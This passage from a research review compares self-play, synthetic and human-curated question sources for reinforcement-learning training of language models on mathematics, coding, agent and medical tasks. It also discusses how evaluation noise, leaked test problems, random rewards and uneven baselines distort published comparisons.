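Absolute Zero generates about as many outputs as the curated run, and R-Zero generates fewer than half as many. By this measure, self-play uses fewer human questions without necessarily using more computation. The comparison is rough because the computation per output varies. The curated run used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and limited answers to 3,072 tokens, while Absolute Zero's main models have about 7 billion parameters and its limit was 8,096 tokens.

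### One question, a million attempts

Wang and colleagues also reduced the training set to one question. They copied it 128 times to fill the batch and sampled eight attempts at each copy, so every step still used 1,024 rollouts. With the best single question, the model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as with all 1,209 questions. Its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% for the larger set.

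Another question that worked well is about the wind on a sail. The pressure is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind speed, and a wind of 8 miles per hour puts 4 pounds on 2 square feet. The solver has to find the speed that puts 32 pounds on 4 square feet. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7, but the dataset gives 12.8. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 58% of its attempts and 12.8 in only 6%. Training therefore rewarded a rounding error, but the model still improved on other problems.

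The model learned to give the expected answer within 100 steps, but its average test score rose by another 3.4 points by step 1,540. This is surprising because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that are all correct. Occasional failures may partly explain the gain. If the model is right 99% of the time and each copy of the problem forms its own group, about ten of the 128 groups will still contain a mistake. Wang and colleagues also add an entropy reward to the training objective, which keeps the attempts varied. The model began to overfit only after about 1,400 steps, when its working on the sail problem turned into multilingual gibberish that still contained a correct calculation, but its answers to test questions remained readable.

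To choose which questions to use, Wang and colleagues first trained a model on all 1,209 questions for 500 steps and ranked them by how much its accuracy on each one varied. At the usual batch size, that takes another 512,000 rollouts and all 1,209 labels. But the ranking was probably unnecessary, because almost every question they tried raised MATH500 accuracy by about 30 points or more. The exceptions were questions on which the model rarely earned a reward.

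The number of questions measures how much outside material the developer supplied, but not how much practice the model had. Yu and colleagues classify one-example training as data compression, which they define as reducing both data and computation. But here it reduced the number of questions by a factor of 1,209 and left the number of rollouts per step unchanged. The model therefore improved far more per question, but about the same amount per rollout.

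The result also suggests the questions weren't teaching the model much new mathematics. Rewarding entropy alone, without checking any answers, raised its MATH500 score by 27.4 points, nearly three-quarters of the gain from the best question. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement from some single questions, and from the full set, to the model learning the answer format. One question can be enough to draw out skills a model already has, but these results don't show that it can teach new ones.

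### Later work on very small training sets

Other researchers have since found similar effects. *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026) tested the same 1.5B model on sets of 8, 16, 128, 256 and 1,209 questions and concluded that a small subset is enough. Its method trains on one question at a time but still needs a pool to choose from, because it selects each question partly by how much the rewards for it fluctuate. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends one-example training beyond mathematics, using a question chosen for the mathematical skills it requires. *ReSI-Math* (2026) describes the evidence for learning from very little data as growing, but its method must reassess the model after each update to choose what it should learn next.

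The most detailed explanation comes from a different kind of training, on-policy distillation. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026), a student model writes its own attempts, and a teacher supplies the probabilities of possible next tokens at every position. An ordinary RLVR rollout receives a single reward, whereas here the student gets feedback on every token. One question with 64 attempts therefore gives it feedback on tens of thousands of tokens per update.

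To measure how varied these lessons were, Fu and colleagues took the points the student reached in its working while training on 17,000 questions and grouped them into 200 clusters by how the teacher represented them internally. Attempts at a single question reached 71.5% of the clusters, and attempts at 16 varied questions reached 98.9%. Accuracy followed a similar pattern, with training on 16 questions matching training on the full set. The cluster measure is coarse because it doesn't count how many times the attempts reached each cluster.

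The quality of the question mattered little. A problem that the student never solved worked as well as one it always solved, and templates that stated no problem worked almost as well as real questions. In this method, a question mainly serves to start the student reasoning. RLVR can't work this way because it needs an answer to check. When Fu and colleagues gave RLVR the same single question, its gain after 1,000 steps was less than half as large.

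Variety in the questions still matters in longer runs. After 300 steps, the student trained on one question averaged 68.5% on three mathematics benchmarks, and the student trained on the full set averaged 69.8%. After 1,000 steps, the scores were 68.4% and 72.1%. The 4B model in the PromptCoT 2.0 experiments, which had already learned to reason at length, also kept improving as its training set grew to 48,000 problems. However, Zhao and colleagues didn't hold the number of rollouts constant, so the extra rollouts may account for some of that improvement.

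### What pretraining supplies

Every approach also depends on the base model's pretraining, which none of these counts include. Absolute Zero shows how much this can matter. With the same procedure and "zero" data, the average mathematics score rose by 10.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 15.2 for its programming version and only 3.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. The programming version started 3.6 points below ordinary Qwen2.5-7B and was 0.7 points above it after both were trained, presumably because it had been pretrained on more code and could learn more from tasks about programs.

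Training between pretraining and the experiment can also go uncounted. Absolute Zero's comparison lists 22,000 examples for some rivals, although they started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that Zhao and colleagues say had already been trained on a million examples for imitation and 150,000 for reinforcement learning. The omission favours the rivals, since Absolute Zero's main models started without that training. PromptCoT 2.0's 4B solver had an even bigger head start, scoring 85.2% on AIME 2024 before training on any of the new problems.

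In self-play, the model relies on its pretraining both to write the questions and to answer them. R-Zero's prompt includes an instruction not to reuse famous contest problems, which is useful only if the model has already seen some.

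## Which approach has done better in published comparisons?

Comparisons between training methods are hard to interpret unless both start from the same base model, because pretraining accounts for so much of a model's ability. The best-known result in favour of self-play is Absolute Zero's win over models trained on tens of thousands of curated examples, but the base models in that comparison differed. With the same base model, self-play has usually come close to curated data without beating it. Synthetic problem sets have beaten open curated ones on strong models. In the closest comparison so far between self-play and a fixed synthetic set, self-play won by two points.

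### Absolute Zero and curated sets

Zhao and colleagues report an overall score of 50.4 for Absolute Zero, the mean of its coding and mathematics averages. The best competing model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 mathematics examples. But the two started from different base models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for this Absolute Zero model and plain Qwen2.5-7B for Open-Reasoner-Zero.

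| Base model | Training | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| | Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| | SimpleRL-Zoo (8,500 mathematics examples) | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| | Open-Reasoner-Zero (57,000 mathematics examples) | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| | Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
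| | AceCoder-Rule (22,000 coding examples) | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 28.5 | 3.4 | 16.0 |
| | Absolute Zero | 31.6 | 6.8 | 19.2 |
| | SimpleRL-Zoo | 33.7 | 7.2 | 20.5 |

When Absolute Zero starts from plain Qwen2.5-7B instead of the coding model, it scores 1.8 points below Open-Reasoner-Zero rather than 1.8 points above. It scores half a point above SimpleRL-Zoo, a difference equal to about two more correct answers on AIME. On Llama, SimpleRL-Zoo scores 1.3 points higher than Absolute Zero.

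The choice of base model is enough to account for the headline lead over Open-Reasoner-Zero. The two Qwen models start only 0.4 points apart overall, but after the same self-play training they are 3.6 points apart, which is twice that lead.

Absolute Zero beats AceCoder by 6.1 points overall when both start from the same coding model. Most of that lead comes from mathematics, which AceCoder didn't train on; in coding, the lead is 1.6 points. Zhao and colleagues also list PRIME-Zero, which was trained on both subjects with 484,000 examples, as starting from the coding model. It scored only 41.5, but its coding average is 19 points below the coding model's score before training, so they may have listed the wrong base model.

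The more impressive result is that training on questions about programs improved mathematics. On plain Qwen2.5-7B, Absolute Zero added 10.9 points in mathematics and SimpleRL-Zoo added 11.0, although only SimpleRL-Zoo trained on mathematics. Zhao and colleagues contrast Absolute Zero's gains with those of models trained on curated coding data, which improved in mathematics by an average of 0.65 points. However, four of those six models started from an instruction-tuned version of Qwen that already scored 37.0 in mathematics, so they had less room to improve. The two that started from the coding model gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, while Absolute Zero gained 15.2 from the same model.

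Matching the results of training on 8,500 mathematics questions is not very hard, though. Wang and colleagues found that training on a single question can improve a Qwen model about as much as training on 1,209. The base models may also have gained a lot just from learning to give usable answers. Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scores 46.7 overall, almost the same as the base model trained with Absolute Zero.

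### Self-play and human tasks for agents

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) makes a more closely matched comparison using agents, which are models that act over many steps in a software environment. It trained the same models in two ways, by self-play and by reinforcement learning on human-annotated tasks. The three environments were ALFWorld, a household described in text; ScienceWorld, which sets simple science tasks; and AppWorld, a collection of simulated apps. Designing tasks for such environments takes a lot of work; AppWorld's creators spent five months on its data.

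In Explorer-Zero, the proposer first explores the environment and then carries out a task itself, so at least one solution exists. Alice provided the same guarantee in the early self-play work. The system saves the final state of the environment, and the solver succeeds if it reaches a matching state. The proposer can also save intermediate states as subtasks. A solver that fails the whole task but completes two of four subtasks gets a reward of 0.5, which lets GRPO learn from a group in which every attempt fails.

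The table gives the percentage of test tasks that each model completed. ALFWorld and ScienceWorld used a 4B model, and AppWorld a 30B model.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Self-Challenging | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Human-annotated tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-annotated tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

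Self-play gave 84% to 92% of the improvement that the human tasks gave, and the human tasks did better in all three environments. This is good evidence that self-play can replace much of the human work where software can check the result.

Self-play followed by training on human tasks worked best. That run had 200 steps of self-play and 150 steps on human tasks, while the run on human tasks alone had only 150 steps. Some of the extra improvement may therefore come from longer training. A run with 350 steps on human tasks would show how much.

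### How much does training the proposer add?

If self-play is better than plain synthesis, a proposer that trains alongside the solver should produce more useful questions than one that doesn't. Huang and colleagues tested this with R-Zero on four base models, the two Qwen3 models and two OctoThinker models. Other researchers made the OctoThinker models by continuing to train Llama. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks, and its fifth column shows the share of R-Zero's total gain that came from training the proposer.

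| Base model | No training | Untrained proposer | R-Zero | Share of gain from training the proposer | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.57 | 45.01 | 49.93 | 67% | 46.42 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.64 | 52.10 | 53.72 | 32% | 52.68 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.64 | 27.51 | 29.32 | 68% | 27.23 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.41 | 36.98 | 38.52 | 73% | 36.60 |

Training the proposer accounted for about two thirds of the gain on three of the models and one third on Qwen3-8B-Base. The shares for the OctoThinker models are less certain because those models gained only two or three points in total. On general reasoning tests, the share varied even more: it was 55% for Qwen3-4B-Base and 15% for OctoThinker-8B. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the untrained proposer's questions slightly lowered the score, while the trained proposer's questions raised it.

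This comparison fairly tests the effect of training the proposer, but it is a weak test of question synthesis because the untrained proposer is a small base model with no seed problems. A pipeline such as PromptCoT 2.0 uses much larger models to write and answer its questions.

In Absolute Zero, training the proposer accounted for 1.4 of the 7.0 points gained, or 20%. An adaptive proposer could contribute more than that, because the proposer still changed in the run that didn't train it directly. The same model wrote and solved the tasks, so training the solver changed the proposer too.

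Other experiments mostly favour training the proposer. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) found that freezing the proposer lowered scores across models and benchmarks. In *Search Self-play* (2025), which trains models to answer questions by searching, a solver facing a fixed proposer soon earned about 0.9 of the maximum reward, which left it little to learn. *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026) reports that training with a frozen proposer brought limited gains and lowered scores on some tests that require several searches.

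In the agent results, however, Self-Challenging beat R-Zero in all three environments, by 42 points in ALFWorld, even though its proposer is frozen and R-Zero's is trained. Self-Challenging's proposer writes a program to check each task, while Liu and colleagues adapted R-Zero to treat the most common final state as correct. A reliable check can apparently matter more than a trained proposer.

Neither R-Zero nor Absolute Zero is consistently better. In Huang and colleagues' tests, R-Zero scored 1.0 to 3.5 points higher in mathematics on all four models, as expected, since it trains on mathematics and Absolute Zero doesn't. On general reasoning, R-Zero was clearly ahead on two models, Absolute Zero was 4.9 points ahead on OctoThinker-3B, and they were almost level on Qwen3-8B-Base. In the SPICE paper's tests of Qwen3-4B-Base, Absolute Zero scored slightly higher overall.

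### PromptCoT 2.0 and curated sets

The test of PromptCoT 2.0 was harder in one respect, because its solvers had already learned to reason at length and so had little to gain from learning the answer format. Zhao and colleagues trained them on PromptCoT 2.0's problems and on several open collections, which they cut to comparable sizes. OpenMathReasoning, OpenCodeReasoning and OpenR1 consist of human-written problems, while OpenThoughts3 and PromptCoT 1.0 also include synthetic ones.

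The mathematics column averages scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the February 2025 HMMT, another high-school competition. The coding column averages scores on two sets of LiveCodeBench problems.

| Training problems | 4B, mathematics | 4B, coding | 30B, mathematics | 30B, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 59.5 | 81.4 | 67.1 |
| OpenMathReasoning | 75.0 | 54.1 | 82.1 | 62.1 |
| OpenCodeReasoning | 70.7 | 60.8 | 77.0 | 69.1 |
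| OpenR1 | 74.1 | 58.8 | 80.0 | 66.0 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 73.2 | 59.8 | 80.1 | 67.8 |
| PromptCoT 1.0 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 82.1 | 68.8 |
| PromptCoT 2.0 | 79.6 | 64.4 | 86.2 | 72.6 |

PromptCoT 2.0 leads the best rival by about four points in every column. Its largest gain was on HMMT, where the 4B model rose from 55.5 to 66.5 and no rival scored above 58.6.

The other collections barely helped, and some made the solvers worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the solvers' earlier training may already have included many of these problems. If so, PromptCoT 2.0 may have done better partly because its problems were new, and new human-written problems might have worked as well. PromptCoT 2.0's sets also include human-written problems, so the table doesn't compare purely synthetic data with purely human data.

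The scaling experiments are stronger evidence for PromptCoT 2.0. When Zhao and colleagues increased the number of training problems for the 4B model, scores with PromptCoT 2.0 kept rising up to 48,000 problems, while scores with the alternatives mostly levelled off after about 24,000. More problems also mean more attempts, but the alternatives should have had that advantage too.

Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate a teacher's solutions, using a PromptCoT 2.0 set with no human-written problems. The comparison set closest in size was OpenMathReasoning, with 4.92 million examples to PromptCoT 2.0's 4.77 million. The model scored about the same on AIME 2024 after training on either set (73.3 with OpenMathReasoning and 73.1 with PromptCoT 2.0), but PromptCoT 2.0 led to higher scores on AIME 2025 (65.6 against 58.1) and HMMT (46.5 against 42.1). PromptCoT 2.0's solutions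 were also about half as long.

OpenThoughts3 and PromptCoT 2.0 used different teachers, and the choice of teacher can change scores a lot. With OpenThoughts3's questions, replacing the teacher QwQ-32B with GPT-OSS-120B lowered the AIME 2024 score from 69.6 to 52.3. PromptCoT 2.0 used GPT-OSS-120B and reached 73.1, so its questions look much better when the teacher is the same. But it also had four times as many examples as OpenThoughts3.

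### Curated sets differ from one another

The result of any such comparison depends on which curated dataset is used. In *SUPERNOVA*, Suvarna, Phan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B separately on each of 83 human-annotated tasks, with equal computation for each. The resulting models solved between 13.9% and 21.5% of the problems in a small version of BBEH within eight attempts. Training on some tasks made the model worse. Neither a task's difficulty nor its similarity to the test questions predicted well how much it would help, so the researchers had to train on each task to find out.

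The researchers used these results to assemble a set of 25,000 examples. Models trained on it averaged 64.6% on four other benchmarks, again with eight attempts. With the same amount of computation, models trained on the Nemotron-CrossThink set averaged 61.2%, and those trained on the General-Reasoner set averaged 57.6%. The seven-point difference between the highest and lowest averages is larger than most of the gaps between self-play and curated data.

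R-Few came close to General-Reasoner's results with 5% of the human questions. That is less impressive if General-Reasoner's data is as weak for larger models as it was for this small one. The same caution applies to SeRL, which matched training on a labelled set drawn only from MATH, and to SynLogic's finding that puzzles could replace half the mathematics questions in a mixture with DAPO's set.

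Suvarna and colleagues also tried to improve their best mixture by synthetically changing the questions. They made questions harder while keeping the answers the same, for example by burying the important information in a long text. None of the changes raised the score.

### Self-play and fixed synthetic questions in medicine

*CasePlay* (2026) includes the most direct comparison of self-play and question synthesis. The system trains a model on multiple-choice questions written from 4,281 published medical case reports. As in SPICE, the proposer gets the report and the solver gets only the question.

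The researchers found that SPICE's questions repeatedly covered the most prominent facts, using only 33% of the clues in an average report over the whole run. Many questions were also poor even when their difficulty was right. Among those that the solver answered correctly half the time, 31.3% scored 0.6 or lower out of 1 for quality.

CasePlay addresses the first problem by extracting up to four "knowledge points" from each report and assigning one to each question. One report describes a woman whose bowel symptoms improved on a steroid and returned when doctors halved the dose. The proposer used that knowledge point to write a question whose answer is steroid dependence. Another question about the same patient is about a biopsy that showed disease although the colon looked normal.

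To address the second problem, the solver also scores each question on how many clues the reader must combine, how many reasoning steps it requires and how plausible the wrong options are. The proposer's reward combines these scores with R-Zero's reward for a 50% success rate.

For the comparison with synthesis, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote about 19,000 questions and answers from the same reports before training began. The solver started from the same model and trained on the same number of questions for the same number of updates. The table also includes the other systems the researchers ran on Qwen3-8B-Base. All of them started from a version of that model that had first been trained to imitate a small set of examples, and each score is an average over seven benchmarks.

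| Method | Reads case reports? | When the proposer trains | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 63.1 |
| R-Zero | No | Throughout | 62.4 |
| CasePlay, frozen proposer | Yes | Never | 63.2 |
| SPICE | Yes | Throughout | 63.7 |
| Fixed questions from DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | Never | 64.1 |
| CasePlay without quality scores | Yes | Throughout | 64.3 |
| DARC | Yes | Before the solver | 65.0 |
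| CasePlay | Yes | Throughout | 66.2 |

CasePlay scored 2.1 points higher than training on the fixed questions and was ahead on all seven benchmarks. More than a third of the total lead came from LiveClin, a test built from patient cases like those in training. The result is similar to one in SPICE, where a solver trained with a fixed proposer eight times its size scored about two points below the full system.

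The rest of the table is less favourable to self-play. The fixed questions did better than both R-Zero and SPICE. DARC, which also writes all its questions before the solver starts training, did better still. Without the quality scores, CasePlay was only 0.2 points ahead of the fixed set. Its advantage therefore seems to depend on rewarding good questions as well as difficult ones, and a pipeline could use the same scores to filter its questions. In a smaller experiment, filtering a fixed set of SPICE's questions this way raised the score after training from 63.5 to 64.3.

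The budgets were equal only for the solver, which trained on about 19,200 questions with eight attempts at each, or 154,000 attempts. If each proposer batch contained 128 reports, CasePlay generated another 77,000 questions and 307,000 answers to train the proposer. With that much extra computation, a pipeline could have tested every question on the solver and dropped those that were too easy or too hard. CasePlay describes no such step for the fixed set. However, a much larger model wrote the fixed set's questions, whereas CasePlay used that model only for the initial examples.

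Each of the four self-play systems had three training runs. CasePlay led DARC by 1.2 points, but this lead is tentative because their 95% confidence intervals overlap on every benchmark. DARC beat SPICE by 0.9 points on Qwen3-4B-Base but lost to it by 0.4 on OctoThinker-3B. CasePlay came first on both base models. R-Zero came last of the four every time, which suggests that the documents matter in medicine.

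### J-Zero and the missing test in mathematics

No published test appears to compare adversarial self-play with a full synthesis pipeline in mathematics or programming using equal total computation. Papers on self-play usually compare new systems with older ones. For example, *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, August 2026) compares its system only with the untrained model and two earlier self-play systems, R-Zero and G-Zero.

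J-Zero adds a third model, a judge that scores the solver's responses, so it can also train on open-ended tasks such as writing. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver's responses score lower. To keep the judge useful as the solver improves, J-Zero trains it on pairs of responses, assuming that the solver's answer is better than the proposer's and that an answer assembled from solved subtasks is better than one written directly.

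These assumptions aren't always right. When Chu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the responses, its choices matched the first preference 87.9% of the time at the start and about 66% later. They matched the second only 21.1% of the time in the first iteration, but more than half the time from the fourth iteration on.

J-Zero performed better than R-Zero and G-Zero. On benchmarks with checkable answers, it raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average from 44.9 to 54.4, compared with 49.6 for R-Zero and 47.4 for G-Zero. It improved for ten iterations, while the other two peaked at the second iteration. On Qwen3-8B-Base, J-Zero reached 58.6 and R-Zero reached 55.0.

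Much of J-Zero's lead over R-Zero may come from outside data. Its proposer and solver start without human questions, but its judge starts as an existing reward model, already trained on a large set of preferences curated jointly by people and AI systems, so the whole system isn't "zero data". With the judge frozen, J-Zero scored 52.7 on the 4B model, so 3.1 points of its 4.7-point lead didn't depend on training the judge further.

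Chu and colleagues' results for R-Zero also differ from those Huang and colleagues originally reported. On the same seven mathematics benchmarks, R-Zero improved Qwen3-4B-Base by 4.1 points in Chu and colleagues' tests and by 7.4 points in the original tests. This 3.3-point difference is larger than J-Zero's 2.8-point lead over R-Zero in mathematics on the same model.

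## What makes these comparisons unfair, and what would a fair one look like?

The gain that Huang and colleagues report for R-Zero differs by 3.3 points from the one Chu and colleagues report. That difference is larger than many published leads of one source of questions over another. Some of it is due to chance. The rest comes from choices of models, tests, checkpoints and rival methods, which can unintentionally favour one method.

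### Noise in small tests

If a model scores 20% on AIME's 30 problems with one attempt at each, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{30}} \approx 0.073,$$

or about 7 points.

Researchers usually reduce this error by averaging over 16 or 32 attempts at each problem. This removes most of the error from random variation between attempts, but none of the error from the choice of problems on the exam. Suppose a model solves 12 of the 30 problems half the time and never solves the other 18. With one attempt at each problem, variation between attempts contributes a standard error of 5.8 points, and averaging over 16 attempts reduces that to 1.4. The choice of problems contributes 4.5 points however many attempts the model makes, so the combined error falls only from 7.3 points to 4.7.

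When two models take the same exam, the choice of problems affects both scores in partly the same way, so the gap between them is more reliable than either score. But repeated attempts with one trained model can't show how much its score would change if it were trained again. Scores can differ as much between training runs of the same method as between methods, as *CompassPlay*'s mathematics results showed.

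Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues measured this noise in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) by testing nine models 20 times each. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The 15 is probably the gap between the highest and lowest scores, because the standard deviation for 30 independent answers can't exceed 9.1 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on small tests.

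Test settings also affect scores. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, changed scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed AIME scores by up to 8 points. Switching between two evaluation programs lowered one model's AIME score from 22.2 to 17.7 and left another's unchanged at 26.6.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under standard settings, averaging ten runs on AIME. The table shows some of the results.

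| Base model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| | LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| | Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 3.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
| | SimpleRL-Zoo | 14.0 | 4.3 | 77.9 |
| | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 |
| | Alibaba's instruction tuning | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |

LIMR and Oat-Zero, two models trained by reinforcement learning, gained 7 to 10 points on AIME 2024 and nothing on AIME 2025, so a paper that reported only the older exam would have shown a large improvement. Open-Reasoner-Zero did well on both exams and beat the instruction-tuned model on five of the six benchmarks in the full comparison. The Absolute Zero paper uses Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo as its curated-data baselines, and its headline lead also depended on a different base model. The two baselines are 11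 points apart on AIME 2025, so a curated-data baseline can be strong or weak.

Many self-play papers already take some precautions. Huang and colleagues average 32 attempts on AIME, then average the scores from seven benchmarks. This average is steadier than any single score, although it gives AIME's 30 problems as much weight as MATH500's 500. Some newer work goes further. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026), which proposes a change to the training method, repeats its main comparisons with three training seeds and its tests, which include AIME 2026, with three evaluation seeds. The variation between evaluation seeds was small compared with the differences between methods.

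### Random rewards and leaked tests

Even careful measurement can't make a comparison fair if the base model would have improved with almost any questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes an experiment in which Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

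Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen had seen the test problems before. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 3.8% and 2.4%. Given the same share of each problem, Qwen completed 20% of the problems in AIME 2024 but none in AIME 2025 or the newer LiveMathBench.

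Wu and colleagues generated long arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen. Training with correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, while random rewards gave no reliable gain and inverted rewards made it worse. They conclude that leaked problems, rather than strong mathematical ability, explain the gains from random rewards. But a better approach to a problem helps less in long arithmetic, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

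Shao and colleagues proposed a different explanation based on clipping, which limits how far one update can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, an update can raise a probability of 50% to 60%, but a probability of 1% only to 1.2%. Random rewards might therefore strengthen whatever the model already does most often, which for Qwen includes reasoning in the style of computer code.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that this effect is too small to provide a useful learning signal. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They test mainly on MATH500, but leaked problems are unlikely to explain Llama's gains, because it could complete so few of them. They also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards didn't consistently help and sometimes did harm. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question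 as open, because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards push Qwen towards retrieving stored answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens instead of questions. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. So the instruction alone can bring out useful behaviour, which training then reinforces.

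*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that formatting improves first. About 86% of the growth in the internal features it tracked came in the first 50 steps. Training for another 2,000 steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even with scoring that ignored most formatting errors. R-Zero's solver trains for only 45 steps, so early changes such as better formatting could account for much of its gain, although the models and training settings differ.

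Whichever explanation is right, a large gain on an old test is weak evidence that the training questions were good, as R-Zero's results on Qwen3-4B-Base illustrate.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 10.3 |
| R-Zero with an untrained proposer | 12.8 | 10.2 |
| Absolute Zero | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| R-Zero | 13.4 | 9.6 |

Questions from each of three sources nearly doubled the score on the older exam, but none raised it on the newer one. This doesn't prove that Qwen3 had seen AIME 2024, because Wu and colleagues tested only Qwen2.5. The pattern also didn't hold on Qwen3-8B-Base, where Absolute Zero raised both scores.

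Comparing two sources on the same base model gives some protection, because both benefit from leaked problems and better formatting. But if random rewards already produce most of the available gain, a good source and a poor one will get similar scores. And if one source's questions happen to resemble the leaked ones, it may win because it helps the model recall more memorized answers.

### Several results for one experiment

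The R-Zero paper also shows how much a result can depend on which number a reader takes from it.

| Measurement | Where it appears | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, mathematics | Main table | 48.64 | 53.72 | 5.08 |
| | Text | 49.18 | 54.69 | 5.51 |
| 4B model, mathematics | Main table | 42.57 | 49.93 | 7.36 |
| | Progress graph | 42.58 | 49.07 | 6.49 |
| 4B model, MMLU-Pro | Main table | 50.58 | 55.47 | 4.89 |
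| | Appendix | 37.38 | 55.47 | 18.09 |

The averages in the main table match the individual scores beside them, so the mathematics discrepancies probably come from separate evaluations or earlier drafts. They are small enough to be noise, but the MMLU-Pro discrepancy is too large for that. The untrained model's MMLU-Pro score differs by 13 points between the two tables, perhaps because of a different prompt or way of extracting answers, and the lower starting score makes the gain nearly four times as large.

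In their tables, Huang and colleagues report results after 45 steps, which was the best of the four checkpoints they plotted for the 4B model. Reporting the next checkpoint would cut the gain from 6.5 points to 3.9. Picking the best of several noisy scores also exaggerates progress. If four checkpoints are equally good and each score has a random error of one point, the highest score will overstate the true level by about one point on average.

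Huang and colleagues partly avoided the bias by using the same number of steps for all four base models in the main table instead of picking the best number for each. Choosing the checkpoint on separate validation problems would avoid it altogether.

### How researchers treat rival methods

A team that proposes a new method usually knows how to tune it well and has less reason to spend weeks tuning a rival. When other teams rerun a method, it often does worse, as R-Zero did in Chu and colleagues' tests and SPICE did in the DARC paper's. Huang and colleagues say all their tables report results after 45 training steps. If that includes Absolute Zero, it trained for less than a tenth of the 500 steps Zhao and colleagues used.

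Published scores aren't a safe substitute for reruns because the settings behind them vary widely. Hochlehnert and colleagues list these settings for many scores. Oat-Zero's AIME score came from one attempt per problem with a limit of 3,000 tokens, while DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts with a limit of 32,768. Testing a rival's released model under common settings removes this difference, but the model may still have had a different starting point or training budget.

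Researchers can also weaken a rival dataset while trying to be fair. PromptCoT 2.0 cut large collections down to a comparable size, which controls for quantity but removes their main advantage. A developer with 200,000 problems would select those of suitable difficulty rather than train on a random sample.

A comparison is also unfair when only one side filters its questions. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of Big-Math's problems would produce no update. If one team trains on 1,000 random Big-Math problems and another removes the useless problems from its own set before training, the second team gets about 1.8 times as many useful questions from the same number of training attempts. Some of its advantage would then come from the filter, which the first team could also have applied to Big-Math.

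### The VisPlay reimplementation

*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) makes a more careful comparison than most. It compares its method, RLCE, with VisPlay, a self-play system that resembles R-Zero but uses questions about images. The tests covered sentiment, humour, people's intentions and users' preferences.

The comparison between VisPlay and RLCE used VisPlay's released training script on the same 9B base model as RLCE, and kept the script's learning rate, group size and difficulty filter. It trained each method three times and chose every method's checkpoint by the same rule, based on validation problems. It also reported VisPlay's results from its usual final iteration, and the compute used. A VisPlay run took 26 to 44 GPU-hours, three to six times as many as an RLCE run.

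VisPlay barely improved on the base model, while RLCE improved on all four tests.

| Method | Intentions | Sentiment | Humour | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3 | 64.9 | 63.1 | 44.7 |
| VisPlay | 55.3 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 42.6 |
| RLCE | 58.5 | 70.9 | 69.5 | 75.4 |

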